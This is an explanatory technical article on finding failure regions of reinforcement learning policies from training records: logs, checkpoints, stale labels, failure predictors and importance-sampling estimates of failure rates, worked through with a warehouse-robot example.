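# Locating failure regions in a reinforcement learning policy from its training history

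## What a failure region is and what a training run leaves behind

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts it to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. Engineers use this method to train robots, driving systems, game players and language models. An agent that does well on average may still fail repeatedly in particular situations, such as from certain starting positions or on one shape of road. A set of such situations is called a failure region. The agent fails many times during training before it performs well, and these failures provide evidence about where its failure regions lie. Much of that evidence is still on disk when training ends, but it comes from earlier versions of the agent, and some of it no longer holds for the finished one.

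### States, rewards and values

An episode is one run of the agent from a start to an end. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Often the agent sees only an observation, such as a camera image, that shows part of the state. The policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour is determined by numbers called weights. The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from there on, r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 and so on, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

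*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, includes a small example in which an agent moves up or down a column of five squares. The episode ends at the top or bottom square, and the three squares between them are s1, s2 and s3, from top to bottom. The only reward is 1 for entering the bottom square. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that always moves down has a return of 1 from s3, 0.9 from s2 and 0.81 from s1.

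The value Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π, and Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following π. For the agent that always moves down, Q(s3, up) is 0.81, because going up to s2 and back delays the reward by two steps. The advantage of an action is Q − V, here 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. V*(s) is the value of s under the best possible policy. No policy beats always moving down in this column, so Vπ for that policy equals V* on every square.

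Nobody can work out V or Q by hand for a robot, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to estimate them. These algorithms use the critic's estimates, which can be wrong, to decide which actions to make more likely.

### Risky states and suboptimal states

A policy can have two different problems in a given situation. It can fail too often, or it can do worse than it could.

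Let x be a configuration, meaning the starting conditions that a tester can set. A rollout is one run of the policy from x. It either ends in failure or does not, and the outcome may vary between rollouts from the same x. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) defines f(x) as the probability of failure from x, taken over all the randomness that the tester neither sees nor controls. The risk region at threshold τ is the set of all x with f(x) > τ. In the paper's simulated driving task, x was the shape of the track and a failure was any collision with a wall. In its humanoid task, x was a standing pose and the agent failed if its head dropped below a set height.

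Other work defines the same boundary in terms of success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the set of states from which a policy succeeds with probability at least p. If every run either succeeds or fails, the states outside that set are the risk region with τ = 1 − p. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, describe a failure boundary between deviations from which a robot policy can recover and those that end in failure, again using a cut-off on the estimated chance of success. The cut-off is a choice in each case, and so is the definition of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a run as failed if its return has not reached a set level by the time limit, so it does not distinguish a robot that crashed from one that was only slow.

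For the second complaint, the quantity is the suboptimality gap, V*(s) − Vπ(s), and the suboptimal region at margin δ is the set of states s where the gap exceeds δ. Researchers who automatically generate training environments call this difference regret when they measure it over a whole episode.

A small change to the column shows how much the two regions can differ. Suppose s1 is icy, so that either action slides the agent into the top square, and the top square counts as a failure. Every policy then fails from s1 with certainty, so the state has the highest possible risk. But V* and Vπ are both 0 at s1, so the gap is 0 and the policy cannot be improved there.

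A policy that moves down from s2 but tosses a coin in s3 never reaches the ice from s3. It eventually moves down to the goal, so f is 0. But it wastes time, which lowers its value in s3. That value satisfies V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ 0.84 against a best possible 1. With δ = 0.1, s3 is suboptimal but safe.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, give a practical example of this, a robot arm that completes its task but uses more energy than it needs to. They call such behavior an optimality bug and argue that testing has focused mostly on crashes and neglected it. In their tests, they found an average of 2,518 optimality issues per environment, but that figure depends heavily on the margin δ, which they set to 0, so any shortfall counts.

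The distinction matters for repair because more training on a hopeless state is wasted, and the mistake to correct lies earlier. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, call an action a fault if it can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. In the icy column, the fault is moving up from s2. They call a state unsafe if no policy can guarantee avoiding failure from it, so the term covers hopeless states but also those with an unavoidable risk of one in a thousand. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) draws nearly the same boundary, around the states from which some policy can avoid failure with probability 1. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, define a bug as a state where the policy could have earned more, which makes avoidability part of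 the definition.

A tester can estimate f(x) by running the policy from x many times. The gap is harder to estimate because V* is usually unknown. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, call regret intractable to compute for many complex tasks. A tester can still get a lower bound on the gap. V* is at least as high as the value of any policy, so if another policy has a higher value from s, the gap at s is at least the difference between the two policies' values.

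Eniser et al. get a bound without a rival. If s′ is an easier version of s, meaning that any solution for s also works for s′, the policy ought to earn at least as much from s′ as from s. If it earns less, s′ is a bug state. Neither this comparison nor one with a rival can show that a policy is near-optimal. A rival may fail to beat the tested agent simply because the rival is weak, so He et al. go too far when they write that such a failure validates the agent as near-optimal.

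A tester who ignores V* and ranks configurations by return alone will fill the list with impossible ones. An early approach to generating hard training environments had the same problem. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) explains that a generator trained only to lower the agent's return is rewarded for building impossible environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) had already replaced low return with regret, estimated from the difference between two agents' returns in the same environment, which favoured environments that were difficult but solvable.

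Screening out unsolvable levels can also remove useful ones. Mead and colleagues treat any level that the agent has never solved as unsolvable and give it a score of zero, which also discards levels that a better agent would solve. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, call a task doomed if their coding agent's pass rate on it is one in eight or lower. Of 150 tasks, 28 had no success in eight runs. A task that is doomed for that agent may still be possible for another policy.

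### A warehouse robot

An imaginary robot carries bins through a warehouse. It starts each episode in an aisle, in a corner or on a ramp. Its developers saved a copy of the policy halfway through training and another at the end.

| Start | Share of starts | Halfway policy fails | Final policy fails | Final policy's failures per million starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 98.9% | 2% | 0.01% | 99 |
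| Corner | 1% | 80% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Ramp | 0.1% | 1% | 50% | 500 |

The overall failure rate p is the average of f(x) over the starts, with each kind of start weighted by its share. For the final policy that is 0.989 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.001 × 0.50 ≈ 0.0016, or 0.16%. The same sum for the halfway policy gives 2.8%. From the halfway policy to the final one, the overall failure rate fell by a factor of about 17, but the failure rate on ramps rose by a factor of 50.

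With τ at 5%, the final policy's risk region consists of corners and ramps, which make up 1.1% of starts and 94% of failures. With τ at 20%, only the ramps remain, although corners cause twice as many failures as ramps.

If a successful episode earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, without discounting, the value of a start is the chance of success from it. The halfway policy succeeds on 99% of ramp starts, so the best possible policy does at least as well, and the final policy's suboptimality on ramps is at least 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. Its suboptimality on corners is less clear. The halfway policy was worse there, and the table doesn't rule out that one corner start in ten leaves the robot wedged behind a shelf where no policy could free it.

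Suppose a tester knows none of this and draws starts at random, in their usual proportions. The expected number of tests up to the first failure is 1/p, about 625. But a run of 625 tests still has about a 37% chance of producing no failures, and the tester needs roughly 1,870 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ramp failures occur on average once in 2,000 tests. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* makes the general point that ordinary sampling easily misses a failure region in a small tail of the operating conditions.

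Failures can be far rarer in real cases than in the warehouse. The median humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues tested failed once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's whole training, to have a 95% chance of finding a single failure. Uesato and colleagues also note that if f were known, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the configuration where f is highest. In the warehouse, this means testing ramps, which reduces the expected number of tests from 625 to 2. Training records are useful because they can provide a rough estimate of f before any testing.

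### The records

A training run can leave five kinds of record, though few teams keep all of them unless somebody planned to.

| Record | What it holds | Question a tester can put to it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The finished policy | What does the policy do from this state? |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the policy's weights from points during training | Did an earlier version handle this start better? |
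| Critic | A network that estimates V or Q | Which states look poor, and where does another action look better than the chosen one? |
| Replay buffer | Single steps: state, action, reward, next state | What happened after this action in states like this one? |
| Training log | Configurations, observations, actions, rewards and outcomes of episodes | Where did the agent fail, and which starts did it seldom meet? |

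The final weights determine how the policy acts in every state, but not how the warehouse responds, so a tester has to run the policy in the world or in a simulator to learn whether it fails. The same is true of checkpoints, which are useful for comparing versions of the policy. For example, the figure of 0.49 for ramps requires a checkpoint saved when the robot could still manage them.

The critic at least reflects something close to the finished policy, because training kept adjusting the critic as the policy changed. But it estimates return, which can be low for several reasons. In the original column, without the ice, s1 has a value of 0.81 and s3 a value of 1 under a policy that is perfect on both squares. The value of s1 is lower only because the walk from there is longer.

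Only some algorithms keep a replay buffer. Off-policy methods can learn from the actions of older versions of the policy, so they store past steps and reuse them. On-policy methods learn only from the current version's actions and clear their store after every update. A replay buffer also has a fixed size, and it drops its oldest steps once it is full, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes. By the end of training, the warehouse robot's buffer may hold no steps from the halfway point, and perhaps none involving ramps.

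That leaves the training log as the fullest history of failures. For each episode, Uesato and colleagues recorded the starting configuration, a description of the agent at that moment (in the simplest version, just how far training had got), and whether the agent failed. They used these records to train a failure predictor, a model that estimates the chance of failure without running the agent. The description of the agent is easy to leave out, but it is needed because earlier policies can fail in different places from the final one. Of the halfway policy's failures, 71% happened in aisles and about one in 2,800 happened on a ramp, but the final policy fails only once in 10,000 starts in aisles. A stale label is an outcome that was true of an earlier policy but no longer holds for the final one. A tester who assumed the halfway outcomes still held would run most tests in the aisles and treat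 the ramps as safe.

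## Preparing the training log: defining failure and checking the labels

To estimate f(x) from a training log, a tester must first decide which episodes count as failures. The simplest criterion is an event that either happens or doesn't. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, used such criteria for three simulated tasks. In Parking, a car has to reach a given space with the right heading, and it fails if it hits a parked vehicle or runs out of time. In Humanoid, a two-legged robot fails if it falls within 300 steps. In DonkeyCar, a car that steers from camera images fails if it leaves the road.

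The time limit is part of the failure criterion. Running out of time counts as a failure in Parking but as a success in Humanoid, so a Humanoid robot that would have fallen at step 301, just after the limit, still counts as a success.

### A yes-or-no event or a distance

A binary label is easy to log but gives little to learn from when failures are few. Uesato and colleagues' median humanoid agent had a failure rate of one in 110,000 episodes, so 300,000 episodes would contain about three failures. The log can instead record how close each episode came to failing, which makes near misses useful too. For Humanoid, Biagiola and Tonella measured this by the smallest distance between the height of the robot's abdomen and the limits that define a fall. For DonkeyCar they used the car's largest distance from the middle of the track, and for Parking the length of the episode.

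They compared the two kinds of label on agents trained on easier versions of the tasks. After they discarded the first 30% of training, 17 failures remained in Parking, 13 in DonkeyCar and 318 in Humanoid, though hardly any of the Humanoid failures recurred with the final agent. They trained one failure predictor on each kind of label, used each to propose 100 configurations, and ran the agent on them. With the continuous measure, the average number of failures found rose from 3 to 12 in Humanoid and from 3 to 10 in DonkeyCar, but stayed at 3 in Parking. They explain that a long parking episode may only mean that the car started far from its space.

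More recent results show that a continuous measure is not always better. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of predictor on logs of the same three tasks, each with 132 to 836 failures. The binary predictor ranked failing configurations more accurately in all three.

Designing a continuous measure also requires knowledge of the task, and the measure covers only the failures its designer had in mind. For the warehouse robot, the smallest distance to a shelf would be a good measure of near-collisions, but it would not detect a robot stuck in a corner far from any shelf. It seems safest to define failure by the event, log the distance as well, and use the distance when there are too few failures to learn from.

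The log should also record the kind of failure. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes an agent that controls a simulated robot by writing code. From round 21 of its training, episodes with runtime errors rose from fewer than 5 in 100 to between 63 and 69 in 100. The overall success rate kept climbing until round 26, so the problem was visible only in the separate counts for each kind of failure.

### What to record

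| Record for each episode | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Running the same start again |
| Random seed, simulator and its version | Repeating the episode as closely as possible |
| Checkpoint number or training step | Telling which version of the policy produced the outcome |
| Amount of exploration noise | Judging whether the policy or added randomness caused a failure |
| Observation, action and reward at each step | Applying a new failure criterion, or finding where the episode went wrong |
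| Snapshots of the simulator's state | Restarting from the middle of an episode |
| Outcome, kind of failure and any system fault | Separating the agent's failures from everything else |

Standard training code covers part of this. The minimal template in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a seed, saves the run's settings, writes a log, keeps checkpoints and evaluates the agent on separate scenarios. The episode-level items usually need extra code, and they can't be added after the run.

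A seed alone may not reproduce an episode. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists reasons why the same test of a mobile robot can end differently, including floating-point arithmetic, the order in which the computer handles events, and communication delays. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a finding by Osikowicz and colleagues that a third of driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator may give inconsistent results. The outcome can also depend on which simulator is used. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping model fails in two simulators and reaches its destination in a third.

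Teams are most likely to leave out snapshots. A configuration restores only the start of an episode, and a different policy starting there may never reach the state where the trouble began. The Accio Team, in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026), restores an office-work agent's files and services either from a snapshot or by replaying the earlier actions. It accepts the restored state only if its fingerprints match those of the original. The team can then compare checkpoints by starting them from the same intermediate state, without rerunning whole episodes.

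### How often to save, and what gets overwritten

Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved every 70,000 learning steps, or roughly every 4,800 episodes. Reliability rose and fell over training. The final version was not a safe choice, and a team that had kept only that checkpoint would have lost better ones.

There is no established rule for how often to save checkpoints. If the policy loses a skill and regains it between two saves, the checkpoints won't show the loss. A tester can also match a logged episode only to the nearest saved version. Storage is seldom a reason to save less often, since a policy with a million weights takes up about 4 megabytes and 50 copies take up about 200. Testing is far more demanding. Uesato and colleagues used 231 CPU-days to measure the failure rates of their 50 versions. A team can save often and decide later which versions to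 test.

A replay buffer overwrites old experience, so the log has to be a separate file, written as episodes finish. The humanoid agents trained for 250 to 300 million steps. A buffer of one million steps would hold at most the last 0.4% of that, or about a thousand full-length episodes, whereas Uesato and colleagues trained their failure predictor on the last 200,000 episodes. If step-by-step data take up too much space, a team can keep them for every failure and a random sample of passes, and still keep the configuration and outcome of every episode.

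### Recorded failures that the final policy would not repeat

During training, many algorithms add random noise to the agent's actions to make it try new things, and some failures in the log happened only because of that noise. In Uesato and colleagues' driving task, the agent failed about half as often when it took its most likely action as when it sampled actions from its policy. On Humanoid, they ran copies of the agent with different amounts of noise and recorded the amount with each outcome. Replaying old failures worked slightly better when they started with those from the least noisy copy than when they ordered them by date alone.

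The earliest episodes are a larger source of useless failures. An untrained agent acts almost at random and fails nearly everywhere, so its failures are weak evidence of which configurations are hard. Uesato and colleagues dropped roughly the first quarter of the Humanoid log. Biagiola and Tonella tried nine cut-offs between 5% and 80% and chose the one whose predictor had the highest precision, which is the share of flagged configurations that were true failures. The best cut-off was 50% in Parking, 10% in Humanoid and 30% in DonkeyCar.

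Those percentages are a weak guide for other projects. Biagiola and Tonella scored the cut-offs against outcomes recorded after the first 5% of training, so a predictor scored higher for matching failures that the final agent may no longer have. Their Humanoid agent also got worse after its initial progress, and cutting off the start of the log doesn't remove a decline in the middle. A plot of the failure rate over training shows where such declines occur. It is better to filter a copy and keep the full log, since a later analysis may need a different cut-off.

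Other recorded failures are not caused by the agent. If a simulator stops halfway through an episode, the log may show that the robot never arrived. A real failure can also be mislabelled as a software fault, for example when a collision is violent enough to crash the physics engine. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system that runs experiments on recommender models. To avoid this second mistake, the system checks for infrastructure symptoms last, because a genuine error can abort a job.

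Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran into two problems while training a language model to maintain a memory store in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*. Some results became attached to the wrong rollout, and their software treated malformed output as an environment error, which removed the model's bad actions from the training data. A log therefore needs a third outcome besides pass and fail for invalid episodes, with the reason recorded. The tester should read some of the invalid episodes before discarding the rest.

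### How many labels change with the final agent

The remaining problem is stale labels. Earlier evaluations of failure predictors on the three tasks treated the recorded outcomes as correct. Xu and colleagues checked those outcomes by rerunning the final agent on most of the logged configurations while testing DreamTest, a predictor that simulates episodes inside a learned model.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
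|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations run again | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Labels that changed | 91 (2.0%) | 845 (7.9%) | 518 (10.0%) |
| Failure became pass | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Pass became failure | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Failure rate in the log | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Failure rate of the final agent | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |

Most of the labels are passes, so changing 2% to 10% of all labels can affect a large share of the failures. Working back from the failure rates, about 60% of the recorded failures in Parking became passes, as did 59% in Humanoid and 38% in DonkeyCar. The recorded passes are no more reliable. In Humanoid, about 57% of the final agent's failures were on configurations that the log listed as passes, compared with about 44% in DonkeyCar and 30% in Parking.

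The old labels are still strong predictors of failure. Humanoid configurations with a recorded failure failed again about 41% of the time, compared with 4% for those with a recorded pass. In DonkeyCar the figures were about 62% and 6%, and in Parking about 40% and 0.5%. A tester who starts with the recorded failures will find new failures much faster than one who picks configurations at random, but will miss a large part of the failure region if they test only those.

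Not every changed label was stale. Xu and colleagues note that labels from single runs are noisy when outcomes are partly random. If a configuration has a 30% chance of failure and the policy never changes, two runs from it will still disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). These chance disagreements should go equally often in each direction. In Humanoid, 439 labels changed in one direction and 406 in the other, a difference small enough to be chance. This is consistent with an unchanged policy, but gains on some configurations could also have cancelled losses on others.

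The split of 71 to 20 in Parking is far too uneven to be due to chance. Biagiola and Tonella also treated only the other two simulators as random, so the likely causes in Parking are a changed policy and exploration noise during training. The imbalance in DonkeyCar is smaller, but still larger than chance would normally produce. It is also in the opposite direction, since the final agent did worse on these tracks than would be expected from the log.

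The new labels also affect how good a predictor appears to be. Xu and colleagues used a score on which a random ranking gets a value equal to the failure rate. In Parking, DreamTest's score fell from 0.156 on the old labels to 0.120 on the new ones, but the random score fell from 0.026 to 0.014. DreamTest's score therefore rose from about 6 times the random score to nearly 9 times. DreamTest had the highest average score on all three tasks with either set of labels.

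### Relabelling a sample

Running the final policy on the whole log may take too much compute, and a sample is enough to find out how far to trust the log.

1. Fix the failure criterion, the time limit and the simulator version. Run the policy as it will run in use, normally without exploration noise.
2. Set aside the invalid episodes and divide the rest by recorded outcome and by period of training. Draw from each group separately. A plain random sample of 500 Parking episodes would contain only about 13 recorded failures.
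3. Add extra configurations of every rare kind, whatever their recorded outcome.
4. Run each configuration several times with new seeds, and record the fraction of runs that fail. Biagiola and Tonella used ten runs in their two random simulators and counted a configuration as failing if more than half of them failed. That rule would pass the warehouse robot's corners, where it fails one time in ten. Even ten passes out of ten leave room for a failure chance of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.
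5. For each period, compare how often recorded failures fail again with how often recorded passes now fail. Put the cut-off for early episodes where the recorded failures begin to fail clearly more often than the passes. If they never do, discard the old labels and use new ones.
6. Keep some of the relabelled configurations out of all training, to test any predictor built from the log.

The third step matters most for skills the policy has lost. Suppose the warehouse tester draws 200 failures and 200 passes from the halfway policy's episodes and runs the final policy once on each. About 6 of the old failures will fail again, nearly all of them in corners. The 200 passes will probably include no ramp starts, and there is an 85% chance that the final policy succeeds on all 200. Running it on 50 additional ramp starts would produce about 25 failures.

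## Predicting failures from the failures of earlier checkpoints

A failure recorded during training may no longer occur in the finished agent, but together the recorded failures show which kinds of starting conditions tend to cause failure. Uesato and colleagues (2018) used this pattern to train a failure predictor. They ran the finished agent mostly from starting conditions the predictor rated as dangerous, then corrected for this selection when estimating the overall failure rate. In their experiments, the method found failures hundreds or thousands of times faster than random testing. It depends on the finished agent failing in roughly the same places as its earlier checkpoints, and the warehouse robot does not.

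### Too few failures to learn from

For a reliable agent, it is too slow to build a failure predictor by running the final policy from many starts, recording which runs fail, and training a classifier on the results. Uesato and colleagues needed 77 hours of random testing to find one failure of a humanoid agent. At that rate, finding 100 failures would take most of a year, and 100 examples are not many for learning which combinations of joint angles are dangerous.

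A search that adjusts the start after every run has the same difficulty, because nearly every run ends in a pass and the results don't show which change brought the agent closer to failing. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) describes this obstacle for methods that repeatedly refit their choice of tests to the failures found so far, since there may be too few failures to fit.

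Earlier versions of the agent fail much more often than the final one, and training has already produced their episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore train a failure predictor on those episodes and use it to predict where the final agent will fail. They call this a continuation approach and the predictor an adversarial value function.

The predictor is a function f(x, θ), where x is the configuration and θ is the logged description of the agent, consisting of its training progress and, for Humanoid, its exploration noise. Each logged episode is one example, labeled 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Fitting the predictor maximizes the probability it assigns to the recorded outcomes. To predict failures of the finished policy, the tester fixes θ at its value for the end of the agent's training and varies only x.

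Failures of earlier checkpoints can be enough to show where the final policy is most likely to fail. Suppose that f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ), where g(x) depends only on the start and h(θ) only on the agent, and that training lowers h without changing g. If the final warehouse policy failed one-hundredth as often as the halfway policy from every start, it would fail on 0.8% of corner starts, 0.02% of aisle starts and 0.01% of ramp starts. Corners would still have the highest failure rate, 40 times that of aisles. To know where to look, a tester needs only g, up to a constant factor, and can learn it from a policy that fails often.

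The real predictor receives x and θ together and does not assume that f splits in this way, so it could in principle learn that the policy gets worse on ramps as training goes on. It needs examples of ramp starts to learn this, and 100,000 warehouse episodes would contain only about 100.

For Driving, Uesato and colleagues used a small network with four layers of 32 units. Humanoid had so few failures among its later versions that they chose a method closer to looking up similar cases. The predictor finds the 32 logged starts most similar to x, and gives each a weight w that grows with its similarity. Its prediction is

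(b + total w of the failures) / (2b + total w of all 32),

where b is a small number that the predictor also learns. If nothing in the log resembles x, all the weights are close to 0 and the prediction is about b/2b, or one half. That is an enormous risk for an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes, so a truly unfamiliar pose would go near the front of the queue for testing. A familiar pose that older versions handled well gets no such attention.

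### Time to the first failure

To search for a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew a large random set of starts and ran the agent once from the start with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this with a new set until a run failed. Each set contained 1,000 tracks for Driving or 10,000 poses for Humanoid. Scoring a start takes very little compute compared with running an episode.

They compared this with random testing and with replay, which reruns episodes from the starting conditions of logged failures, most recent first. The table gives the median number of episodes each method needed to find a failure across five agents, with the range in brackets.

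| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Replay of logged failures | Found none | 10,000; found none in one of five runs |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |

Replay, which retests the agent on situations where it failed earlier in training, is a useful baseline because it uses the same log as the predictor and needs no model. On Humanoid, replay needed about 11 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure in the median case, and the predictor needed about 300 times fewer than replay. On Driving, replay found no failures in any of the five agents. Each agent had learned to handle the tracks it had once failed on, even though the training tracks had sharper turns than the test tracks. A predictor trained on those records still found a failing track within a median of five attempts.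 The useful information in the log was evidently what the failing tracks had in common.

Replay also cannot find new failures. Xu and colleagues count a failure as new only if its configuration does not match a logged failure, so replay always scores zero on their measure. It can still check whether old problems persist, using little compute.

The Humanoid predictor was far from accurate but still useful. A median of 33 episodes means that, out of 10,000 poses, the one it rated most likely to cause a fall did so about 3% of the time, compared with about 0.001% for a random pose. Ranking 100,000 poses in each set lowered the median to 11 episodes. Ranking only 1,000 raised it to 173, which is still several hundred times better than random testing.

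The saving in time was smaller. The search for a Humanoid failure took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the overall speed-up was 61-fold. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a summary of DeepMind's work, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) write that failures which would have taken days to find can be found in minutes. This is true of the search but excludes the time spent training the predictor.

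Two details limit how far these figures apply to other projects. First, the Humanoid agent under test was the most reliable saved version that the predictor could identify, so some of the training data could have come from later versions. A team testing its last checkpoint can train the predictor only on earlier ones. Second, the improvement over random testing depends on how rare failure is. Xu and colleagues tested a simpler predictor on their own Humanoid agent, which failed from 6.6% of starts, so no method could find failures more than about 15 times as often as random testing. The predictor was a plain network that Biagiola and Tonella had used without any description of the checkpoint. When it ranked 3,000 candidates, the top 50 contained 11.6 new failures on average, while methods with no predictor found at most 4.

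### Estimating the failure rate

A tester who runs the policy only from dangerous starting conditions will see far more failures than users will. To recover the real failure rate, the tester has to weight each failure to correct for this selection, a method called importance sampling.

Let P(x) be the probability of start x in normal use and q(x) the probability that the tester picks it. After n runs the estimate is

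p̂ = (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed.

If the tester picks corners six times as often as they occur, each corner failure counts as one sixth of a failure. The expected contribution of one run is the sum over x of q(x) × P(x)/q(x) × f(x). The q(x) terms cancel, leaving the sum of P(x)f(x), which is the true failure rate p. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it averages p over many repeated evaluations, for any q that is above zero wherever failures can happen.

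The choice of q still matters, because it determines how widely the estimates scatter around p. The scatter is smallest when the mean square of one run's contribution is smallest. That mean square is the sum of P(x)²f(x)/q(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can never be less than the square of the sum of P(x)√f(x), and it reaches that minimum when

q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x).

Without the square root, q would be proportional to P(x)f(x). If every start has some chance of failure, the mean square would then be exactly p, the same as for random testing. Weighting by f sends so few tests to the safe-looking starts that the occasional failure there carries a huge weight. The square root matters because chance plays a part in each run, and it would make no difference if f were 0 or 1 for every start.

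Uesato and colleagues carry this out with their predictor in place of the true f:

1. Draw a start from normal use and keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise draw again.
2. Run the agent from the kept start. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
3. After T runs, divide the total by T and multiply by the average of √f(x) over a very large random set of starts. This average needs no runs, because it involves only the predictor.

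They also allow powers of f other than one half. A higher power may work better if the predictor overestimates risk, and a lower one if it underestimates risk.

They measured the savings by counting how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to have a 95% chance of falling between a third of the true rate and three times the true rate. On Driving, random testing needed 11,000 episodes and the predictor needed 750, a saving of more than 14-fold. On Humanoid, random testing needed 510,000 and the predictor needed 15,000, a 34-fold saving. These gains are necessarily much smaller than the gains in search, because an estimate must account for the many starts with a small risk as well as the worst starts, which are all a search needs.

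The same estimator can help a team decide which checkpoint to ship. Uesato and colleagues tested each of the 50 saved Humanoid checkpoints with the same budget and picked the one with the lowest estimated failure rate. With random testing, the median pick failed once in 30,000 episodes, worse than the last checkpoint, which failed once in 50,000. Random testing found too few failures to tell many of the checkpoints apart. With the predictor, the median pick failed once in 100,000 episodes, and all five repetitions chose a better checkpoint than any of the five with random testing. The comparison may understate the advantage, because it counted two checkpoints that never failed in 160,000 reference episodes as failing once in 160,000.

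### The warehouse robot's missing ramps

Suppose the warehouse tester trains a predictor on the halfway policy's episodes and it learns the halfway failure rates perfectly. The tester then uses it to allocate tests of the final policy. P√f is 0.01 × √0.8 ≈ 0.0089 for corners, 0.989 × √0.02 ≈ 0.1399 for aisles and 0.001 × √0.01 = 0.0001 for ramps. Dividing each by their total, about 0.1489, gives its share of the tests.

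| Start | Share in normal use | Halfway policy fails | Final policy fails | Tests under the halfway predictor | Tests under a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 98.9% | 2% | 0.01% | 93.9% | 71.9% |
| Corner | 1% | 80% | 10% | 6.0% | 23.0% |
| Ramp | 0.1% | 1% | 50% | 0.07% | 5.1% |

Corners get six times their normal share of tests, which is an improvement. Ramps get only about two-thirds of their normal share, whereas a perfect predictor would have given them about 50 times their normal share.

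A run of 1,000 tests includes, on average, 60 corner starts, with about 6 failures, and 0.67 ramp starts. The chance of no ramp start is (1 − 0.00067)^1000, or about 51%. Ramps account for 0.05 percentage points of the final policy's 0.16% failure rate, so about half of all such runs miss 31% of the risk. In about another 20% of runs, the robot starts on a ramp but succeeds, and the estimate misses the same share.

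The estimate is still unbiased, so it averages to the true 0.16% over many evaluations, but the tester will normally do only one. Each ramp failure has a weight of 1.49, so a single one in 1,000 tests adds about 0.15 percentage points. An evaluation with no ramp failures gives about 0.11% on average, and an evaluation with one gives about 0.26%.

The tester would not see this problem from the reported standard error either. A typical evaluation finds six corner failures and no others, which gives an estimate of 0.10% with a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points. The method's actual standard error, counting the rare evaluations that hit a ramp failure, is about 0.10 percentage points. The reported figure is too low because the data from a typical evaluation include no ramp failures, which cause most of the variation between evaluations.

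Mathematicians who study rare events have described this problem in simpler settings. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) notes that the underestimate appears even though importance sampling is unbiased by design. In an example from *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), a random number can be dangerously high or dangerously low, and the sampler concentrates on high values. A run of 1,000 samples almost certainly includes no dangerously low value, and the estimated probability of danger comes out about 46% too small. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) describes a case with four equally likely danger zones. If the sampler is aimed at only one, its estimate settles at a quarter of the true probability, with a small reported error.

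The halfway predictor still helps a little, cutting the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 1.6 compared with random testing. A perfect predictor would cut it by a factor of about 8.5. But the halfway predictor makes ramp failures harder to find. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 8,900 tests with the predictor, compared with about 6,000 random tests.

A common safeguard against a badly overconfident predictor is to draw some of the tests from normal use, regardless of the predictor's ratings. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* calls this defensive importance sampling and notes that it bounds the worst-case variance. If the halfway policy had failed on only one ramp start in a million, tests chosen using the predictor alone would have included a ramp start about once in 149,000. With half the tests drawn from normal use, the rate would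 be at least one in 2,000. Even then, most runs of 1,000 tests would include no ramp starts.

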